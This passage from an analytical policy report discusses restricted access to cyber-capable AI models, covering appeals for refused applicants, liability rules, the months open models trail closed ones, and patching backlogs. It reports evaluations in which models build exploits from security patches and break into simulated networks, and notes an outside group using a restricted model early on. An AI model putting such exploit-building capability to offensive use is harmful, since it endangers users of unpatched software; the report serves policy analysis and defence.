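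An applicant may also never get a decision to contest. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, a developer of security software describes applying to Anthropic's programme after blocks had made Claude nearly unusable. Anthropic told the developer to ask Cursor, which said it was still working on the feature and would offer it to enterprise teams first. This is one person's complaint from early in the programme, and Anthropic now has a route for applicants who use other companies' platforms. Lavinda had a similar experience inside a university. After receiving a 25-seat workspace, Lavinda asked the university, as its policy required, whether supervised students could use it with public data. Eighteen days later the university had sent only an automatic receipt.

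General law gives refused customers limited help. American businesses can mostly choose their customers, subject to laws against discrimination. Crowell & Moring warn that the Accord's signatories may raise antitrust concerns by meeting to agree on standards, and a firm that all six refused under a shared rule might allege a collective boycott. It would have a much weaker case against a company that had decided alone. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to contest some fully automated decisions and have a human review them. A freelance bug hunter who failed an automated identity check might use this right, but would have to show that losing access to a more permissive model affected them significantly.

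An applicant whom the US government leaves off its trusted partner list has no right of appeal and may not even know that officials considered them.

Export control is older and, on paper, fairer. Officials who plan to refuse an export licence normally tell the applicant the legal basis and, as far as national security allows, the specific considerations. The applicant then has 20 days to respond. Anyone "directly and adversely affected" by a decision of the Bureau of Industry and Security can appeal to its under secretary within 45 days, but the appeal doesn't suspend the decision. The Export Control Reform Act exempts such decisions from the usual court review of agency action, although a constitutional challenge may still be possible.

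These rules would have been little use against the June directive on Fable and Mythos. Anthropic would have had to appeal to an under secretary about a letter his superior had signed, and the department soon withdrew the letter anyway. An Indian engineer who lost access wasn't the exporter and would first have had to argue that the decision affected them directly. The engineer's other option was public pressure. The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (2026) describes an open letter to the Commerce Secretary from researchers and from leaders at Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom. A maintainer without well-known supporters couldn't count on such a letter. The restrictions were gone two weeks later, though nobody outside the government can tell how much the letter contributed.

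| Who refused | Reasons given | Who can reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | Nobody named in its terms |
| Anthropic | A general list of factors | Nobody named on the programme page |
| US government, through the partner list | None | Nobody |
| US government, through a licence refusal | The legal basis, and more where secrecy allows | The under secretary, usually at the exporter's request |

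### Whom each rule makes more careful

The five main ways to assign responsibility for misuse are contract, negligence, strict liability, licensing of recipients and insurance. They differ in who has a reason to take more care, which the freight case can illustrate with invented numbers.

Suppose a developer has admitted 1,000 firms like the tester's, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a $4 million loss. The expected harm is $4,000 per firm per year. A firm can pay $1.6 million of any loss, so others would bear $2,400 of the expected harm. A stricter check would cost the developer $1,000 per firm per year and halve the risk. It is worth doing because it would prevent $2,000 of harm per firm per year, twice what it costs.

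| Rule for the part the firm can't pay | Developer's yearly cost per firm without the stricter check | With it | Does the developer do the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract only, and victims can't recover from the developer | $0 | $1,000 | No |
| Negligence, if courts expect the stricter check | $2,400 | $1,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability, under which the developer pays whether or not it was careless | $2,400 | $2,200 | Yes, just |

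A contract alone gives the recipient a reason to supervise its staff, but only up to the amount it could lose. It gives the developer no financial reason to vet applicants more carefully, though the developer still has its reputation to protect.

Negligence liability gives the developer a reason to be only as careful as courts expect. That works well in the table, but a judge would have to know what a good check looks like, and there is no agreed standard yet. If courts accepted the ordinary check as good enough, the result would be the same as in the first row. A careful developer also owes nothing when misuse occurs, so the freight company would still lose $2.4 million.

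Strict liability compensates the victim and makes the developer consider every precaution, including ones that no court has thought of. But it can also lead developers to refuse small customers. A developer that earns $1,500 a year from a small security firm would keep it under the negligence rule, where the firm costs it $1,000. Under strict liability the same firm costs $2,200, so the developer would do better to refuse it. This is true even if the firm prevents $50,000 of damage a year at local hospitals, because the developer pays for the harm its customers do but gets no credit for the harm they prevent.

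Licensing would move the decision to a public body that approves testers. Singapore has required licences for companies that sell penetration testing (authorised test attacks) since 2022. A tester would risk losing the right to work in the profession, not just an account. The developer, though, would have less reason to be careful, because it could cite the licence in its defence. Officials may lean towards refusing, since bad approvals are more likely than bad refusals to make the news. But unlike the other four options, a licensing law normally gives refused applicants a right of appeal, as Singapore's does.

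Compulsory insurance could cover the shortfall. If every firm with exploit-writing access had to hold $4 million of cover, the extra $2.4 million would cost at least $2,400 a year at the assumed risk, plus the insurer's expenses. The insurer would have the same reason as the developer to check the firm, and could charge less to firms with good controls. But insurance pays only when the firm is legally liable, and a firm might not be liable for a tester's private crime. Many policies also exclude state-backed attacks. The cover would be hard to price as well, because insurers set prices from past losses and developers haven't published how often approved users misuse these models.

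For exploit-writing tiers, it would probably be best to make the recipient liable to both victims and the developer for misuse of its accounts, and to require it to carry insurance so that it could pay claims. The developer would be liable if it fell short of a published standard for checking applicants. For malware analysis and other lower-risk work, ordinary contracts seem enough, because an insurance bill of $2,400 a year could keep out more freelancers than attackers.

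None of this would make a developer more careful about refusing people. Damages would be a poor remedy for wrongly refusing someone, since nobody can say what a refused maintainer would have found with the model. A written reason and a second reviewer would cost much less, and Anthropic already has staff who re-review individual blocked prompts.

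## How much time does restricted access buy?

Gatekeepers can justify turning away honest defenders mainly by the time that other defenders gain. This *head start* runs from when defenders get a capability until it appears in a model that anyone can run. Differential access is worthwhile only if defenders can do something useful in that time. Critics who expect dangerous skills to spread anyway mostly accept that there is a head start but argue that it is too short to rely on.

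The length of the head start varies between defenders:

head start = lag of open models − time the defender waited for access

Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview immediately, on 7 April, but individual bug hunters couldn't apply for a Mythos model until October. If open models take seven months to match Mythos Preview, the partners get a seven-month head start on attackers and the bug hunters get about one month. If open models take four months, attackers will have an equally capable model before bug hunters can apply for one.

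### How far open models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index and uses it to work out how long open models take to match closed ones. The index covers general ability, so it is only a rough guide to hacking ability.

Britain's AISI measured cyber skills separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. AISI gave two Chinese open models 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, made by Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

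AISI then tested both models on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model. AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore understates DeepSeek's lag.

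Two other measurements also cover only cyber skills. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research rated 291 tasks by how long they take people. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cyber version of Epoch's index to place Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3.

| Measurement | What it covers | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
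| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Attack tasks of different lengths | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | An index of cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

AISI reported that the cyber gap had narrowed from six to ten months in 2025. Epoch's October figure suggests that open models had not caught up with Mythos Preview by the summer. Counting back six or seven months from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before Glasswing began. The figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because Epoch used different tests and a different model.

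Open developers can also lengthen the lag. The Axios article *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, in controlled environments.

### Why a benchmark lag can mislead

These measurements cover past models, and Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts it about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber benchmarks, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. AISI warns that the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open models will repeat such a jump. If open models kept to the old trend, they might take seven months longer than the usual four to seven, and so wouldn't match Mythos Preview until 2027. This estimate is crude, and it wouldn't hold if open developers made a jump of their own.

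There are signs that they might. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, close to the 57.2% that Mythos Preview scored in US government testing. Different testers produced the two scores, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they are only four months apart. Mythos 5 was still far ahead at 78.0%.

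The lag also depends on the skill, and open models probably trail very little at finding flaws but much more at exploiting them. On CyberGym, where a model gets a description of a known flaw and has to make the program crash, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Epoch thinks the best models are near the highest score that test allows, so a tie there may hide a real difference. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies found that even GLM-5.2 matched leading US models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. But CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

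Price matters too, because an attacker can keep trying. The evaluation company Vals had models break into two simulated company networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report that draws on WIRED, OpenAI's GPT‑6 Sol with Daybreak access met about 81% of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model met 73%. The gap was wider in the harder network, where OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. But an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model, so an attacker could make at least five attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with OpenAI's. Repeated attempts help when failures are partly due to chance, but they won't give the model a skill it lacks.

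Simulated attacks can also make models look more dangerous than they are, since AISI's network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zorz reported that Zero Energy, the hardened AISI network that two OpenAI models broke into, also had nobody watching for intruders, that AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects credentials, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. An open model that matches an older closed one on such a network might still fail against a company with a competent security team.

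Zero Energy also shows how quickly models improve. GPT‑5.6 Sol, which became widely available over the summer, failed every time to take over a network that GPT‑6 Astra, released in September, could take over. A defender who has used the whole head start on one generation of models soon needs another head start for the next.

### What defenders found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. When Anthropic brought Mythos to Amazon's government cloud, it emerged that some participants in its pilot programme had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That number is self-reported, and Anthropic hasn't published how severe the flaws were or how many have been fixed, according to unwire.hk. The May figure covers only serious flaws, so comparing the two doesn't show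 how fast the work grew.

Epoch found that 21 notable organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. The best evidence that defenders fixed the flaws they found comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months.

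Restricted access may not explain all of this. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change both to more capable models and to much better techniques for steering them. Glasswing also included up to $100 million in credits, and Epoch suggests that older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. On curl, a heavily checked library for transferring data, Mythos Preview found a single low-severity flaw.

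Mosk's study of Glasswing partners is consistent with this. The partners' disclosures more than doubled relative to those of Chinese firms, but rose about 40% relative to those of 26 large firms from elsewhere, according to a social media post that Mediafax reproduced. Firms outside China could use good public models, so 40% is probably closer to what the restricted model added.

### Where "under 1% patched" comes from

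The claim that under 1% of Glasswing's flaws had been patched dates from 22 May and concerns open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself, not the partners' own code. Anthropic's public dashboard that day, preserved on the security mailing list Openwall (2026), listed 23,019 candidate flaws. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 that had been patched, which is 0.4% of the candidates.

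Critics soon used the figure against the whole project. In June, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but wrote that almost none had been patched, and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's ledger of individual findings and counted 202 fixed out of 26,153, or 0.8%. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches at the time, or 1.6%, so whether the claim still held in September depended on which of Anthropic's counts one used. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data, but anyone can repeat his count.

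The latest figures come from the dashboard of 2 November, published by Anthropic (2026). Every count in this table is the company's own.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

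The share of candidates is a poor measure of how well maintainers are coping, because most candidates have never reached a maintainer. Anthropic reports a flaw only after an outside security firm has reproduced it, unless the maintainer has agreed to take unchecked reports. These firms had reviewed only 6,376 candidates by November. The share of reported flaws is a better measure, and it doubled in just over five months.

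That is still slow. Maintainers patched about 100 reported flaws a month between the two dates, and at that rate the other 4,458 would take nearly four years. Some of these flaws can wait. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers agreed in only 51.3% of cases. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them. But several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

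Waiting has its own risk. Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. If other people could find those flaws while they sat in Anthropic's queue, attackers could probably have found them too.

### A fix can help the attacker

A patch protects only the people who install it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw it fixes. Working out an exploit from a patch used to require scarce experts. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits for eight of them without help. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

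Open models now have some of this skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases from security fixes that Mozilla had published in the browser's code but not yet shipped to users. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim and cost about $1,000 to produce. Mozilla had used its head start about as well as anyone, but its users were still exposed between the publication of the fixes and the release of the update.

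### The arithmetic of a head start

As an invented example, suppose defenders know of 10,000 flaws, fix 1,000 a month and have a four-month head start. They fix 4,000, which leaves 6,000 open when attackers get an equally capable model. In general:

flaws left open = flaws at the start − (flaws fixed per month × months of head start)

The table applies this to different rates of repair. The first two columns of results use the ends of AISI's current range, and the last uses the longest lag AISI measured in 2025.

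| Flaws fixed each month | 4 months | 7 months | 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8,000 left | 6,500 left | 5,000 left |
| 1,000 | 6,000 left | 3,000 left | None left |
| 2,000 | 2,000 left | None left | None left |

With a four-month head start, doubling repairs from 1,000 to 2,000 a month fixes another 4,000 flaws. At the original rate, the head start would have to be four months longer to achieve the same. Gatekeepers can't easily extend it, since its length depends mostly on what open developers do, but funding maintainers and engineers would directly raise the repair rate.

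The simple sum leaves out three things. If users take a month to install each fix, the last month's repairs come too late and 7,000 flaws remain exposed. If new models find another 500 flaws a month, 8,000 are left. And if 1,000 of the original flaws would cause nearly all the damage, defenders who start with those can fix them in a month, so even a short head start is very valuable.

People disagree about whether the backlog of bugs is finite. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders who work through it finally have "a chance to win, decisively". By November Mozilla was reporting fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox after each round of scanning. But Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the discovery results of Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security. The backlog may be finite for any one model and still grow again with the next. If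 so, a head start on each generation would help defenders, but none would clear the backlog permanently.

### What restriction cost defenders

The June directive kept defenders from Mythos 5 for up to 18 days, about 15% of a four-month head start, but the actual loss was probably smaller. Glasswing partners could still use Mythos Preview, which Epoch considers only modestly weaker, and most already had more flaws to fix than they could handle. The government's order caused this loss, so the loss counts more against restricting access by nationality than against checking applicants.

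Blocked requests may have done more harm because they affect the slowest part of the work, which is checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms partly because it can write an exploit to test a flaw. Fable won't write exploits, so outsiders get help finding flaws, which is already plentiful, while only approved users get the help with testing that would save maintainers hours. Claude Security reduces this problem for Enterprise customers, but a volunteer without that plan still has to apply for access.

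How much organisations lose by being left out altogether depends on what they lacked. Open-source maintainers got reports from Anthropic without access to Mythos, and those who asked for fewer reports wouldn't have gained much from a tool that finds more flaws. Companies with programmers to spare could use public models. Anthropic says customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks with Opus 4.7, which is available to everyone. That is over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by the same date, mainly because the companies were fixing their own code. The loss in ability to find flaws now looks fairly small. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, and the general model Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%.

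Small security firms had a stronger complaint, because their clients pay them to prove that flaws are exploitable. Nobody has published how many of these firms lost work or how many break-ins excluded defenders could have prevented, so the harm from restricting access is even less well measured than the benefit.

### What would show that it was worth it

The best test would be to run an open model against the versions of software people have installed, as soon as one matches Mythos Preview at writing exploits. A tester could compare software that Glasswing partners had searched since April with similar software they hadn't. If the open model could exploit far fewer serious flaws in the partners' software, and firms using only public models hadn't improved as much, the head start would have been worth a good deal of inconvenience to honest users.

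The head start would not seem worthwhile if the open model did equally well against both groups, if most of the flaws it exploited had been waiting in someone's queue for months, or if attackers had the restricted model all along. The Discord group that used Mythos Preview from its first month apparently did no harm with it, but a more serious intruder would have kept quieter.

Counts of newly disclosed flaws can't show how much time restricted access buys. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a rush of critical disclosures in late October that became known as "Black October". His best guess is that defenders had brought in more people and money to patch the internet, and he reads reports of overworked emergency teams as a sign that the system was working. But disclosures would also surge if attackers were finding the flaws first. Investigators would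 need to know which flaws attackers had used before a fix was available, and whether a model had helped them.

In an early case that Axios reported in August, researchers at the company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This shows that attackers don't have to wait for an open model as good as Mythos. Defenders lose their head start gradually, as each open release makes more attacks practical.

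Outsiders may be able to check part of the record. Anthropic publishes a fingerprint of each finding in its ledger and reveals the details once the disclosure period ends. If attackers exploited a flaw after Anthropic recorded it but before the maintainer heard about it, the delay in reporting wasted some of the head start. However, the dates come from Anthropic's own records, and by September it had updated the ledger only twice. Outsiders could rely on the timing only if Anthropic added fingerprints as it found flaws.
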